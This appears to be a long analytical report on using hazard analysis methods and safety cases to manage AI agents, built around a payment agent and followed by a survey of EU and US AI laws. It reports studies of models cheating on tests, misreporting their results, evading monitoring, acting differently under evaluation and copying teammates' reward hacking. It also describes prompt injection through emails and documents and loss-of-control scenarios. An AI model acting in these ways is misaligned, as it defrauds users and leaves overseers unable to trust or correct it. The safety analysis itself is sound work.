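FMEA works poorly even before the customer adds anything, because the model is a single part whose main failure is "gives the wrong output", a description too vague to help a programmer much. HAZOP works well on the original agent. Combining "more" with "payment" suggests that the agent might pay an invoice twice, and "other than" suggests that it might pay the wrong supplier. But once the design intent is to do whatever the customer asks, a harmful request no longer counts as a deviation.

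STPA handles new commands best, because an analyst can ask its four questions about each one. Combinations of tools are harder to check. A tool that only reads email can't move money, and a payment tool that acts only on the customer's instructions is fairly safe. But if an agent has both, a stranger can email it hidden payment instructions that it mistakes for the customer's. The number of pairs to check grows quickly, from three with three tools to 15 with six and 1,225 with 50.

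An analyst could reduce this work by asking about types of tool, such as those that bring in text outsiders can write and those that move money. The developer could require human approval whenever outside text leads to a payment, and this constraint would also cover future tools of these types. Someone would still have to classify each tool correctly, and might overlook that a calendar can bring in outside text, since strangers can often send invitations to it.

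Someone also has to be responsible for the description. Ziosi and colleagues point out that general-purpose AI blurs the roles of developer, supplier and user, and that companies have no standard way to list which components depend on which. They warn of blind spots where one company's product connects to another's. An oil platform's operator can at least physically inspect what its contractors have installed.

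One solution is to limit the uses that a safety case has to describe. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, which covers the most capable general-purpose models, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) say a safety case should state which uses and changes it covers, so that any others require a new one. They suggest that developers may have to write safety cases for specific applications instead of for general release. This would make premise 4 true, but only by making the deployment less open-ended, and open-ended use is much of what the developer of a general assistant sells.

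Another solution is to argue about what the model can do instead of how people might use it. If tests show that a model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, the developer doesn't need to list all the ways people might try to use it for that. Buhl and colleagues call this an inability argument and expect it to stop working as models improve.

That has probably happened already for cyberattacks. AISI found in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out a range of unauthorised attacks in simulations with its protective filters switched off. The argument was also never much use against smaller losses, such as an agent paying the wrong supplier, because these don't require dangerous abilities.

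### A component that may recognise a test

Engineers can usually assume that a valve will behave the same way in a test as in service. Buhl and colleagues warn that AI systems may change their behaviour to pass an evaluation, in which case good test results would be poor evidence of how they behave in normal use.

Models can also give unreliable accounts of what they have done. AISI gave five frontier models a set of cybersecurity tests, and all five took banned shortcuts. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that when AISI asked them afterwards whether they had cheated, the models called their behaviour wrong less than half the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then took them anyway. This doesn't prove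 that the models planned to deceive anyone, because a model that has learned to pursue high scores could break the rules without such a plan.

STPA can deal with some of this, because the analyst asks when a command would be unsafe before asking why the agent might give it. The agent must not pay an unapproved supplier, whether it is confused or scheming, and the bank's software can block the payment either way. Feedback is the weak point, because the developer may learn what the agent did only from the agent's own summary. In that case, the analyst should treat the summary as an unreliable sensor and check it against the bank's records. Such checks may become more important, since AISI has argued that models could become harder to monitor over time, according to The Decoder.

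Strategic behaviour also undermines the common practice of multiplying safeguards' failure rates. Suppose two safeguards each miss one wrongful payment in 100. If they fail independently, both will miss about one in 10,000. But an agent that looked for payments neither safeguard would catch could get them through far more often, just as an attacker can cause a supposedly rare sensor failure at will.

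### Coglianese and Crum's leash

Coglianese and Crum argue that the variety of AI is a reason to require risk management. They compare a fixed rule to a guardrail, which keeps cars on a road that somebody has already mapped, and risk management to a leash, which lets a dog explore while a person holds on. When harms are hidden or hard to define, they argue, management-based regulation may often be the only practical option. The company knows its product best, and the law can require it to look for harms, record what it finds and keep looking after release.

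Under this proposal, a regulator deciding which AI systems to regulate would first ask whether a person doing a similar task would face some kind of risk regulation. If so, the AI system presumably should too. If not, the regulator could ask what is the worst the AI could cause. For a system that recommends films, the worst may be that customers cancel their subscriptions.

They also want regulators to compare an AI system's mistakes with those people already make. This is sensible, since a payment agent that sends one payment in 1,000 to the wrong account might still make fewer mistakes than a tired clerk.

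However, one of their own examples shows a weakness of the leash. In 2018 a self-driving test car hit and killed a woman crossing a road at night in Arizona. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not determine what she was. The safety driver, who was there to take over if the software failed, was allegedly watching television on her phone.

Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer might have told the company to do more testing at night. That may be right, but the car already had a human supervisor holding the leash, and she wasn't paying attention. A developer with a million agents at work can't give each one a human supervisor, so it would have to rely mainly on automatic limits, which are more like guardrails than leashes.

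Coglianese and Crum's argument from variety also applies to auditors. If AI has too many uses for a regulator to specify which outputs are unacceptable, an auditor will find it hard to tell whether a company has considered enough of those uses. Her job is easier in one way, because she only has to find gaps in one company's analysis, not write a rule that suits every company. They accept that without continuing oversight, companies may just "go through the motions".

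### Six conditions that favour safety cases

Buhl and colleagues compare safety cases with specific rules and list six conditions under which safety cases are the better choice. They conclude that the frontier AI industry suits safety cases, although they rate high risk only as "possible" because experts disagree about it. The last column of this table gives a complication for each condition.

| Condition | Why it favours safety cases | Complication |
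|---|---|---|
| Experts don't know which precise actions make the system safe enough. | Rules might require precautions that are inadequate or unnecessary. | Reviewers may also struggle to recognise a good safety case. |
| Rules are slow to change. | They go out of date and lock in poor practices. | A safety case also goes out of date when the model or its tools change. |
| Developers know much more than the regulator. | They are better placed to choose precautions. | They can leave out problems that the regulator doesn't know to ask about. |
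| The activity is very risky. | The benefits are more likely to justify an expensive analysis. | Experts disagree about how risky frontier AI is. |
| The duty covers few developers. | The total cost is lower, and the regulator can review each case more thoroughly. | Far more companies build products on the models. |
| Developers can afford to comply. | The cost is less likely to be a serious burden. | Many of the companies that build products are small. |

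These conditions are good evidence that regulators would write bad rules for frontier AI, but weaker evidence that safety cases would work, since the same lack of knowledge could undermine both. If experts can't say which precautions make a model safe, a reviewer will find it hard to judge the ones a developer has chosen. Offshore engineers, by contrast, understood a good deal about gas, fire and steel before any law required a safety case.

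The point about numbers also applies only to the handful of companies that develop frontier models. Buhl and colleagues' definition of a developer leaves out firms that build products on those models, and the firm behind the payment agent could be one of thousands. If each had to produce its own safety case, many would find it as costly as small British firms found workplace risk assessments.

In a footnote, Buhl and colleagues mention two other considerations, the regulator's capacity and how far the developers' aims match the regulator's, that don't clearly favour either approach. Premises 5 and 6 depend on these considerations, so the six conditions leave a large part of the argument untested. They do discuss reviewers at length elsewhere, and warn that using safety cases may be "inadvisable" if nobody solves the problems of method and review.

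### Commercial pressure, secrecy and incident data

An oil company has strong reasons of its own to prevent an explosion, which could destroy its platform and kill its workers. Even so, HSE found neglected equipment on many platforms after a period of low oil prices. An AI developer may have weaker reasons to be careful, since most of the harm from its product could fall on other people, such as a customer whose money a payment agent sends to a fraudster.

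Delay also puts a developer at a disadvantage in a fast-moving market. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company, lists five reports on OpenAI and Google models dated between 10 and 18 November 2026. A developer whose analysis recommended a three-month delay could expect rivals to release several models in the meantime. The MIT AI Risk Initiative includes this kind of race on its list of risks.

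Secrecy is a problem in both industries. The public can't read British offshore safety cases, and Buhl and colleagues think AI safety cases may not be fully public either. They suggest regulators could explain individual decisions or have outsiders audit their reviews. Secrecy could do more harm in AI, because a company that builds a product on someone else's model needs to know which hazards the model's developer found.

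Researchers could study offshore leaks only because they had records going back to 1992. AI has no equally long record. The MIT AI Risk Repository includes a framework based on 499 publicly reported AI incidents and another based on 135 incidents with chatbots, but these leave out incidents that nobody noticed or reported. Coglianese and Crum suggest a mandatory central reporting system and point out that American aviation already has an anonymous system for reporting dangerous behaviour by pilots.

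AI does have one advantage, because software can keep a detailed log of what it does. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents worked on software. The agent seriously misrepresented its success in around 2% of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in around 2%. One agent reported that it had converted a set of tests, but it had deleted one that it failed to convert.

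Two per cent of 8,600 sessions is about 170, which may be enough for a developer to see whether a change in training or monitoring helps. If developers had to share such logs, a regulator could compare the hazards in a company's analysis with the misbehaviour in its logs. That would be a better test of honesty than reading the analysis alone, though customers might reasonably object to sharing their sessions.

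### Who could check the analysis

HSE's specialists could find faults in early offshore safety cases because they understood the engineering. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that AI regulators may have to pay more than usual to attract comparable experts. But higher salaries would solve only part of the problem, because nobody yet knows how to show reliably that a model with very dangerous abilities is safe. Even an expert reviewer might recognize a weak argument without knowing what a good one would look like.

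Offshore reviewers also had an agreed measure of risk. HSE guidance treats a yearly risk of death above one in 1,000 as intolerable. Ziosi and colleagues cite an American aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing. AI developers more often set capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra precautions.

Many developers also measure how much risk a new model adds compared with an earlier model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that risk across the industry could then rise unnoticed. If each release adds 10% to the risk of the last one, ten releases will make the risk about 2.6 times as high, even though each increase looks small.

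Buhl and colleagues also give an example of a direct limit, under which the system must have less than a one in ten million chance each year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. A regulator can't confirm this from experience, because it would need about 30 million system-years without such an event to be 95% confident that the system met the limit. Aircraft engineers can partly avoid this problem by combining the measured failure rates of separate parts, though the aircraft batteries that malfunctioned in 2013 show how badly wrong such estimates can be. Nobody has similar failure rates for the parts of a language model.

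The pace of change in AI makes reviewing even harder. Offshore operators now review their safety cases thoroughly every five years, and they had about three years to get the first ones accepted. Many AI models would be out of date before a review that long was complete.

Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators begin with provisional bodies that only give advice. A third party could also write a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. As the most advanced models improve, regulators could turn well-understood practices into specific rules for models at the earlier level. This seems especially useful because it would let scarce reviewers focus on whatever is new.

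### A legal limit on cheating

A regulator that can't judge a company's analysis could instead measure how the company's agents behave. Gray Swan tests how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant of a scenario run five times. In one example, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

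OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate of the 20 models, at 0.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Differences this large make a performance rule look practical. A law could ban the sale of agents that cheat in more than 10% of runs without listing all the ways to cheat. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which makes it harder for developers to train models on them.

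The limit would have to be fairly loose. If each scenario had only one variant, a model would do 125 runs, and a single case of cheating would give it a rate of 0.8%. Its true rate could easily be as high as 4%. The real test probably has more runs, but a limit of 1% might still, purely by luck, pass GPT-6.2 Astra and fail GPT-6.2 Sol, which scored 1.1%.

Agents may also behave differently when they work with other agents than when they work alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. Of the agents that saw a cheat labelled "accepted", 94% cheated too, and most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared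 with 2% of the others.

An agent could therefore pass the legal test when tested alone and still cheat constantly in a team. The law would have to specify how many agents the test involves and what they can see of each other's work. For an open-ended deployment, the regulator would need to know how customers will combine agents. Hazard analysts face the same difficulty with tools.

The ranking could also change with the test. GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of Gray Swan's best performer, carried out unauthorised attacks in AISI's simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. The newer version may have improved, but Gray Swan's test can't show whether it did because it covers ordinary tasks. AISI also treats its cheating figures as lower bounds because the AI monitor that reviews each run may miss some cases. A developer trying to meet a legal limit could train its agents to cheat less,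 or accidentally train them to cheat in ways the monitor doesn't catch.

A cheating rate doesn't measure the damage either. An agent that handles 1,000 jobs a day and cheats on 0.8% of them cheats eight times a day, and each time could mean a missing file or an empty bank account. The Decoder reports that AISI warned the harm could grow even if the rate stays constant, because more capable models could find ways to cheat that are more harmful and harder to detect. A legal limit on the rate would therefore need to become stricter as agents gained power.

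Low-stakes cheating may still be a useful warning. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that such cheating is a sign of worse problems where the stakes are higher. A regulator could set a loose limit on cheating rates to keep the worst agents off the market, then examine the hazard analysis of any developer whose agents suddenly began cheating more often.

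## What hazard analysis has found in AI systems

A regulator who asked to see a developer's hazard analysis would need some idea of what a good one contains. Suppose the payment agent now works for a small building firm. It reads the firm's email, finds the invoices and pays them from the firm's bank account.

### Four questions about "send payment"

An STPA of this agent might start with two losses. The firm could lose money, or a supplier could not be paid what it is owed. The second loss matters because an analyst who listed only the first would conclude that the safest agent never pays anyone.

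The firm's owner is at the top of the control structure. She tells the agent which suppliers it may pay, and she can switch it off. Below her, the agent can get messages from the email service, which anyone can write, and order the bank to send payments. The bank confirms each payment to the agent, and the agent reports to the owner. The owner hears about payments only from the agent, so she should also get the bank's statements directly.

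The analyst then asks STPA's four questions about the command "send payment":

| When would it be unsafe if the agent... | Unsafe control action | Safety constraint |
|---|---|---|
| did not send a payment? | The agent does not pay an approved invoice that is due. | The agent must pay approved invoices on time or tell the owner why it can't. |
| sent a payment? | The agent pays into an account that it knows about only from an email. | The agent must pay only into accounts that the owner has confirmed by phone. |
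| | The agent sends many small payments that add up to a large sum. | The bank must refuse any payment that takes the day's total above £2,000. |
| sent it too early, too late or out of order? | The agent repeats a payment before the bank has answered the first order. | The agent must wait for the bank's answer before it tries again. |
| stopped too soon or continued too long? | The agent keeps making a monthly payment after the contract has ended. | The agent must cancel a monthly payment when the contract ends. |

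A fraudster can avoid the rule that requires human approval above £500 by asking for 20 payments of £450, but the daily limit would block the fifth. He could get around that limit by taking £450 a day, but the constraint on bank accounts would stop even the first payment, provided the owner actually phones her suppliers.

Anyone can check the £500 rule against a bank statement and a list of approvals. The daily limit, also a fixed rule, is just as easy to check, but nobody can tell from a bank statement whether the table needed another row. The £500 rule also works against causes nobody thought of. If the agent reads £400.00 as £40,000, the owner gets a chance to stop the payment even if no analyst considered a misplaced decimal point.

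An agent that can send payments and also manages files, calendars and customer records might have 40 commands, and asking four questions about each gives the analyst 160 cells to fill in. If three yes-or-no facts affect whether a command is safe, such as whether the supplier is new, each cell splits into eight and the total rises to 1,280. At five minutes a cell, the work grows from about 13 hours to about 107. The analyst can skip combinations that make no difference, but she has to decide which ones those are, and a team in a hurry will probably skip too many.

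Safety tests of the underlying model are not a substitute for this work. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), agents are often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same models working as chatbots. A model that refuses to help with a fraud in conversation could still carry one out as an agent.

### Turning a hazard into a rule

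*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) analyses a similar agent, which resolves calendar clashes and can list events, change them and send emails. In the paper's example, the user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a meeting with a colleague. The agent moves the meeting and, in its email about the change, tells colleagues about the appointment.

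Doshi and colleagues start their version of STPA by asking whom the system affects and what those people value. The user values privacy, so a leak of private information is a loss. The other people at a meeting value prompt notice of changes, so a delay is also a loss. The researchers turn these losses into two requirements, then make each precise enough for a computer to enforce. An email must not include details of an event that its recipient is not attending. After changing an event, the agent must immediately email everyone attending it.

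The privacy rule depends only on whether Bob is on the guest list, so it requires no judgement about what is embarrassing. A filter for sensitive content would have to recognise that the appointment's title was private, and might fail. To enforce the rule, a separate program would check each command before it took effect, so the protection would not depend on the agent following instructions.

That program would block some actions, require others, allow safe ones and ask the user about the rest. Doshi and colleagues want it to ask few questions, because people who are asked to confirm too many actions get used to the requests and stop paying attention. The £500 rule has the same weakness, since an owner who has to approve 60 payments a day will probably stop reading them.

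Doshi and colleagues tested their rules on a mathematical model of the agent. Without the rules, the software used to check the model quickly found sequences of actions that leaked private data. With them, it checked every sequence up to a set length and found no leaks, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. This is better evidence than a list of hazards, but the researchers had not yet built the program that would enforce the rules on a real agent. The guarantee also depends on every tool labelling its data correctly.

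The researchers started with the leak as their example, so the study is better evidence that engineers can turn a known hazard into a rule than that STPA finds unknown hazards. They also deliberately chose a narrow agent, because they think a general-purpose agent does too many things for anyone to state precise safety requirements for it.

### Image generators, sepsis alerts and insulin pumps

Shalaleh Rismani of McGill University has led several studies of how FMEA and STPA work on AI systems. One of them, *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, reports interviews at six companies with 30 people whose work involved the social and ethical risks of AI. None of them was an expert in safety engineering, and they had about five minutes' introduction to each method and ten minutes to discuss it, so their views were first impressions.

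The interviewees liked the structure that both methods offered, because their own companies looked for such risks in inconsistent ways. But they questioned how either method would work for a system with many uses or no defined use. One said it was very hard to get people to write down a model of an entire system. Another said they had no idea whether a future harm was "10% likely, 90% likely", which would make an FMEA's occurrence score little better than a guess. The interviewees also expected resistance from product teams, whose managers reward them for launching products. They were interested in exploring STPA only if they saw concrete evidence that it worked.

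Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, then tried both methods on software that generates images from written descriptions. They held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who developed or evaluated such software. Rismani applied each method to three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with filters, and using the product to plan a film. Each of the six analyses took 10 to 12 hours.

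Across the three stages, she listed 47 failure modes with FMEA and 47 unsafe control actions with STPA. The paper gives the total as "50+", perhaps because many items on the two lists describe the same problem. One of the listed problems was that a filter for removing non-English text from the training data might also remove new English words, many of which come from marginalised groups. Artists from those groups might then find that the software could not draw what they asked for.

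Both methods revealed that hazard, but STPA also revealed problems between teams. For example, the ethics team might send its filtering requirements too late for the product team to use them. An engineer who examined only the filter would miss this problem, because the filter would work as specified.

Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to validate predicted harms that have not happened. They instead compared their lists of hazards with published research, though this can confirm only hazards already reported. But some of the unreported hazards would be easy to test. A developer could run the language filter on a few thousand sentences of recent slang and count how many it removed. This would show whether the filter removes slang, but not how much that harms artists.

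*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applied STPA to three systems. One warns doctors that a premature baby may be developing sepsis, another sets insulin doses for people with diabetes, and the third generates images for storyboards. The storyboard case drew on eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants, the same numbers as in the 2023 study, so it may not be independent evidence.

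The sepsis alert shows why testing the model is not enough. Even if an audit found the alert acceptably accurate, a baby could die because a doctor misunderstood it. The analyst also has to find out how much choice the doctor has. An alert she can ignore is feedback, but one the hospital requires her to follow is in effect a command, and the analyst should ask when that command would be unsafe.

STPA normally assumes that a system's abilities stay fixed, so the researchers added a type of loss scenario for AI in which retraining, an update or a new use makes existing safeguards inadequate. For example, a hospital might analyse the sepsis alert carefully and then receive an update that changes which babies trigger it.

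The image generator was the hardest of the three to define. Rismani and colleagues found that a boundary around "use of the demo" was too vague to show which hazards anyone could control, so they narrowed it to making and publishing one storyboard. This made the analysis manageable, but it no longer covered other uses of an image generator, each of which would need its own analysis.

### About 50 gaps in the public record

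AI developers also use agents inside their own companies to write software, and some of these agents may be able to change the systems that train and test later models. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues examined how a developer could lose control of such an agent. They consider control lost when people can no longer restrict, check, undo or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

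They studied an imaginary developer. They combined real developers' published safety policies and reports with current laws to describe how a typical company might oversee its coding agent. They assumed that the company already had sensible protections, such as restricted access, automated monitoring and human review of code. Then they applied three methods:

| Method | Question | Example of a finding |
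|---|---|---|
| STECA (systems-theoretic early concept analysis) | Is the plan for controlling the system complete and consistent? | The plan includes a power to pause the agent but does not identify who holds it. |
| STPA | When would a command be unsafe? | Safety staff stop the agent only after it has produced something harmful. |
| FRAM (functional resonance analysis method) | How could ordinary variations combine to cause harm when nothing has failed? | Managers gradually relax several checks at once, for the same reasons. |

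STECA found about 50 gaps or inconsistencies. Four control actions had no named owner: maintaining the access rules, assessing catastrophic risks and summarising them every quarter, pausing or restricting the agent, and reporting incidents. The documents also named an official who could widen the agent's deployment before a full audit, but none who could narrow it.

Nobody is assigned the power to narrow a deployment or the power to pause or restrict the agent. These two gaps overlap, so the researchers may have partly counted the same problem twice. The official who can widen the deployment also has authority over scaling decisions, which a company might reasonably take to include scaling back. But a company shouldn't have to settle that question in an emergency. In the STPA, slow decisions were one reason an order to stop the agent could come too late, and staff who don't know who can give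 the order will lose more time.

The count of fifty gaps may overstate the problem, because the documents were public statements, not operating manuals. A developer could have a named person responsible for each of the four actions and never publish the names, as Carlucci and colleagues also point out. A regulator could probably resolve many of the gaps by asking for an organisation chart. The lack of information about risk assessments and quarterly summaries is harder to excuse, because the law already requires them and outsiders should be able to verify them.

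The three controllers in the STPA were the safety staff, the software engineers and the agent itself. One of its eight hazards was that the safeguards do not match what the model can do. The resulting constraint requires the developer to detect any mismatch and then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. This is sensible, but harder for an inspector to check than the building firm's daily limit, because she would first need a way to measure the model's abilities and the strength of the safeguards. An STPA at this level of detail produces goals that still need rules to implement them.

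The FRAM analysis is the most interesting of the three because it describes how harm can get through even when nothing breaks. If four independent checks each miss one harmful change in ten, all four will miss about one in 10,000. If managers relax each check a little, to save time or avoid false alarms, until it misses two in ten, all four will miss 16 in 10,000, which is 16 times as many.

FRAM also identified less obvious ways checks could weaken. The company may adopt a new model while its monitoring still suits the old one. Over time, the agent may write many of the tests that engineers use to judge its work. A reviewer who reads the agent's explanation of a change before examining the code may look for reasons to agree with it.

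Nobody has confirmed that any of this happens in practice. FRAM depends on watching how people actually work, and the researchers had only documents. They expect that other analysts would draw a different control structure and find different hazards. They also dropped two patterns from their list, one because the assumed protections made it unrealistic and the other because it was an ordinary software problem. Dropping them makes the remaining patterns more credible, but the researchers had no data to rank those that remained.

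Carlucci and colleagues argue that testing only the model would not have revealed these problems. They are surely right, since a model test can't show who has the authority to switch the model off. But an experienced auditor might have noticed the missing owners by reading the same documents, and the study doesn't compare its methods with an auditor's review. The researchers also ruled out HAZOP and FMEA on theoretical grounds, without trying them.

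In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) had earlier tried to make such analyses easier. They wrote prompts to help analysts think of AI-specific causes for each part of a control loop, including the controller's decisions, its model of the situation, its sensors and any delays. They demonstrated the prompts on an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats.

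The prompts could help a team that knows a lot about valves but little about language models. But they cover only a simple loop with one controller while the system is in use. Barrett and colleagues list several arrangements they have not fully addressed, including groups of AI agents, systems that improve themselves and systems with no single controller. These omissions matter because agents in Vaid's experiments behaved much worse in teams than alone. Barrett and colleagues also don't address whether a developer should build or release a more capable system.

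### Language models as analysts

Filling in 160 cells is tedious, so researchers have tried using language models to do it. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), Qi, Zhao and colleagues asked ChatGPT to carry out STPA on an automatic emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand. Its work was too unreliable without human help. It could outperform human experts when the process was carefully designed, although its results tended to be less comprehensive. Language models have improved so much since 2023 that these findings are weak evidence of what they can do now.

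Newer tools can still introduce errors. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model may cite a safety standard that doesn't exist or that applies to a different industry. The model may also write a constraint that nobody can test, such as "the system should be safe". The tool may keep no record of which model produced which part of the analysis, so an engineer who finds an error can't trace its source.

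One program prevents a model from skipping any of STPA's questions by creating a slot for each question about each command. The model must fill each slot with an unsafe action or a reason the question doesn't apply. Yet when different models analysed the same system, GPT-4o produced 48 entries and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 248. Each command gets four entries, so GPT-4o must have included 12 commands in its control structure and Claude Sonnet 4 must have included 62. Most of the difference therefore arose when the models decided what the system contained, before they answered any questions.

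The longer list isn't necessarily better. No safety engineer independently scored the analyses, so nobody knows how many of the 248 entries matter or what both models missed. Using a language model saves a lot of time in writing the list but little in checking it, because someone still has to review every entry. At one minute each, that takes more than four hours, and a reviewer may start approving entries out of habit, just as the building firm's owner might with payments.

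Better instructions help. Tetteh and colleagues wrote 20 requests designed to provoke bad analysis, such as invented references or excessive confidence. With 21 specific instructions, including one to make every constraint measurable, the model handled 80% of the requests fully safely, up from 10%. General advice to be helpful, harmless and honest made no measurable difference. The researchers wrote the requests, the instructions and the scoring rules, so a test by outsiders might find a smaller improvement.

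Tetteh and colleagues also had models analyse the program itself, to test whether the models would identify eight safeguards that such a program needs, such as a log of every request to the model. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together identified all eight, while GPT-4o and its smaller version identified three. The researchers conclude that the model's ability is the main limit. But the GPT-4o pair identified six without special instructions, so the instructions may have distracted those models. The scores also come from keyword searches, which tend to favour models that write more.

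One of the eight safeguards is to treat the description of the system as untrustworthy, because somebody could alter it to steer the analysis. This danger is new to hazard analysis because a language model might follow an instruction such as "ignore the payment tool" in a supplier's manual, where a human analyst would wonder who had written it.

Carlucci and colleagues also used language models, one to suggest possible causes for each unsafe control action and another to sort those causes into groups. They reviewed the results themselves and warn that using the models may have skewed which causes they considered. This approach seems reasonable, provided people also look for causes that the models did not suggest.

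### Measuring the harm prevented

All these studies found plausible hazards, but none measured whether hazard analysis prevented any harm. The closest to a measurement is still Google's own estimate from its pilot study on the reliability of its software services. The people interviewed in 2022 wanted evidence that STPA works, and these later studies provide examples of what it produces but no data on whether using it made systems safer.

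Researchers could test the building firm's agent much more cheaply than an oil platform, because they could run it thousands of times with imaginary money. A team would use STPA to design safeguards for one version of the agent, while another version would have only the £500 approval rule. Testers who had seen neither set of safeguards would write 10,000 invoices, some fraudulent. The researchers would then compare how much money each version lost and also how many genuine suppliers it failed to pay, because an agent could avoid losing any money by refusing every invoice.

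The comparison should measure the money lost as well as the number of frauds, because the £500 rule might miss most frauds but stop the few that cost the most. Several teams should carry out the STPA separately, since one good or bad analyst could otherwise decide the result. A third version of the agent should have both kinds of safeguard, which a sensible firm would probably choose. The people approving payments would also need a realistic workload, because someone who sees three requests a day will check them more carefully than someone who sees 60.

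The testers could include only frauds they had thought of or read about, so the trial might miss the unfamiliar attacks that hazard analysis is supposed to help with. The researchers could reduce this problem by freezing both sets of safeguards and testing them again a year later against frauds that criminals had invented in the meantime.

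## How AI laws and developers combine rules with risk analysis

None of the main AI laws in Europe and the United States would require a company to run such a trial, and most would not apply to the building firm's agent at all. They cover either a list of sensitive uses, such as credit scoring, or the few companies that train the most powerful models. Within those limits they combine fixed rules with duties to analyse risk. This was the position in early December 2026:

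| Law or code | In force | What it fixes | What the company decides | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Yes | Nine banned practices | Only how to stay clear of them | National authorities | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | From December 2027 or August 2028 | The steps of a risk management process | Which risks it finds and how it reduces them | National authorities | €15 million or 3% |
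| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes | Duties to test the model and reduce large-scale risks | The methods | European Commission | €15 million or 3% |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Yes, but voluntary | Four risks to examine, deadlines, contents of reports | Other risks, scenarios, how much risk is acceptable | The Commission's AI Office | None of its own |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | A published framework, incident deadlines | What the framework says | Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
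| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | A published framework, incident reports | What the framework says | A new state office | $1 million, then $3 million |

### Europe's bans and its postponed duty

Article 5 bans practices such as social scoring, emotion recognition at work and scraping the internet for faces to build recognition databases, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. The first eight bans took effect in February 2025. A ninth, on systems that generate child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, took effect in December 2026. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives the maximum fine for a banned practice as €35 million or 7% of turnover.

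Apps that "undress" people in photographs were already in use when legislators added the ninth ban, so it fits the usual pattern of a fixed rule that follows the harm. But the ban came fairly quickly, as part of the Digital Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act. The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026)). A legislature can evidently write a rule in about a year when almost everyone agrees on what to forbid.

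Article 9 has taken much longer. It applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that score exams, sort job applications or decide who gets a loan. The text, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, sets out four steps. The company identifies the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" of using the system as intended. It estimates those risks and the risks from foreseeable misuse. It looks for other risks in data collected after release. Finally, it adopts measures against the risks identified in the first step.

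Because the process is meant to repeat, a danger discovered after release should count as a "known" risk in the next round, even though the fourth step, read literally, leaves it out. A more serious weakness is that the steps, like the procedure that let the hospital teams overlook missed doses, contain no prompts.

Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. The European Parliament Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) explains that the Commission requested them in May 2023 and that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, 41 months after the request. The American environmental regulator needed about as long to make a rule in the 1990s. The delay is one reason why the Omnibus postponed the duty to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to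 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. A duty to analyse risk can therefore be delayed when the detailed rules it depends on are late.

It also costs an estimated €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems, according to Commission figures reported by Mills. That amount would hardly matter to a bank but might matter to a small recruitment firm.

### Does the Code of Practice require hazard questioning?

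Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means those capable enough to cause harm on a very large scale. Their developers must evaluate them with recognised protocols, including attempts to make them misbehave, and assess and reduce systemic risks (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*).

A developer can show that it complies by following a voluntary code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, and xAI for the safety chapter only. Meta is not on the list. Under *Article 55*, a developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

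The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code that deals with dangerous models. It calls for a "structured process" of identifying risks, which goes like this:

1. The developer begins by "compiling a list of risks that could stem from the model", based on five broad types, such as risks to public health and to fundamental rights.
2. It continues by "analysing relevant characteristics" of those risks, such as how quickly they could do harm and what might cause them.
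3. It decides which of them are systemic.
4. It adds four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
5. It writes "appropriate" scenarios for each risk, and chooses how many to write and how detailed to make them.

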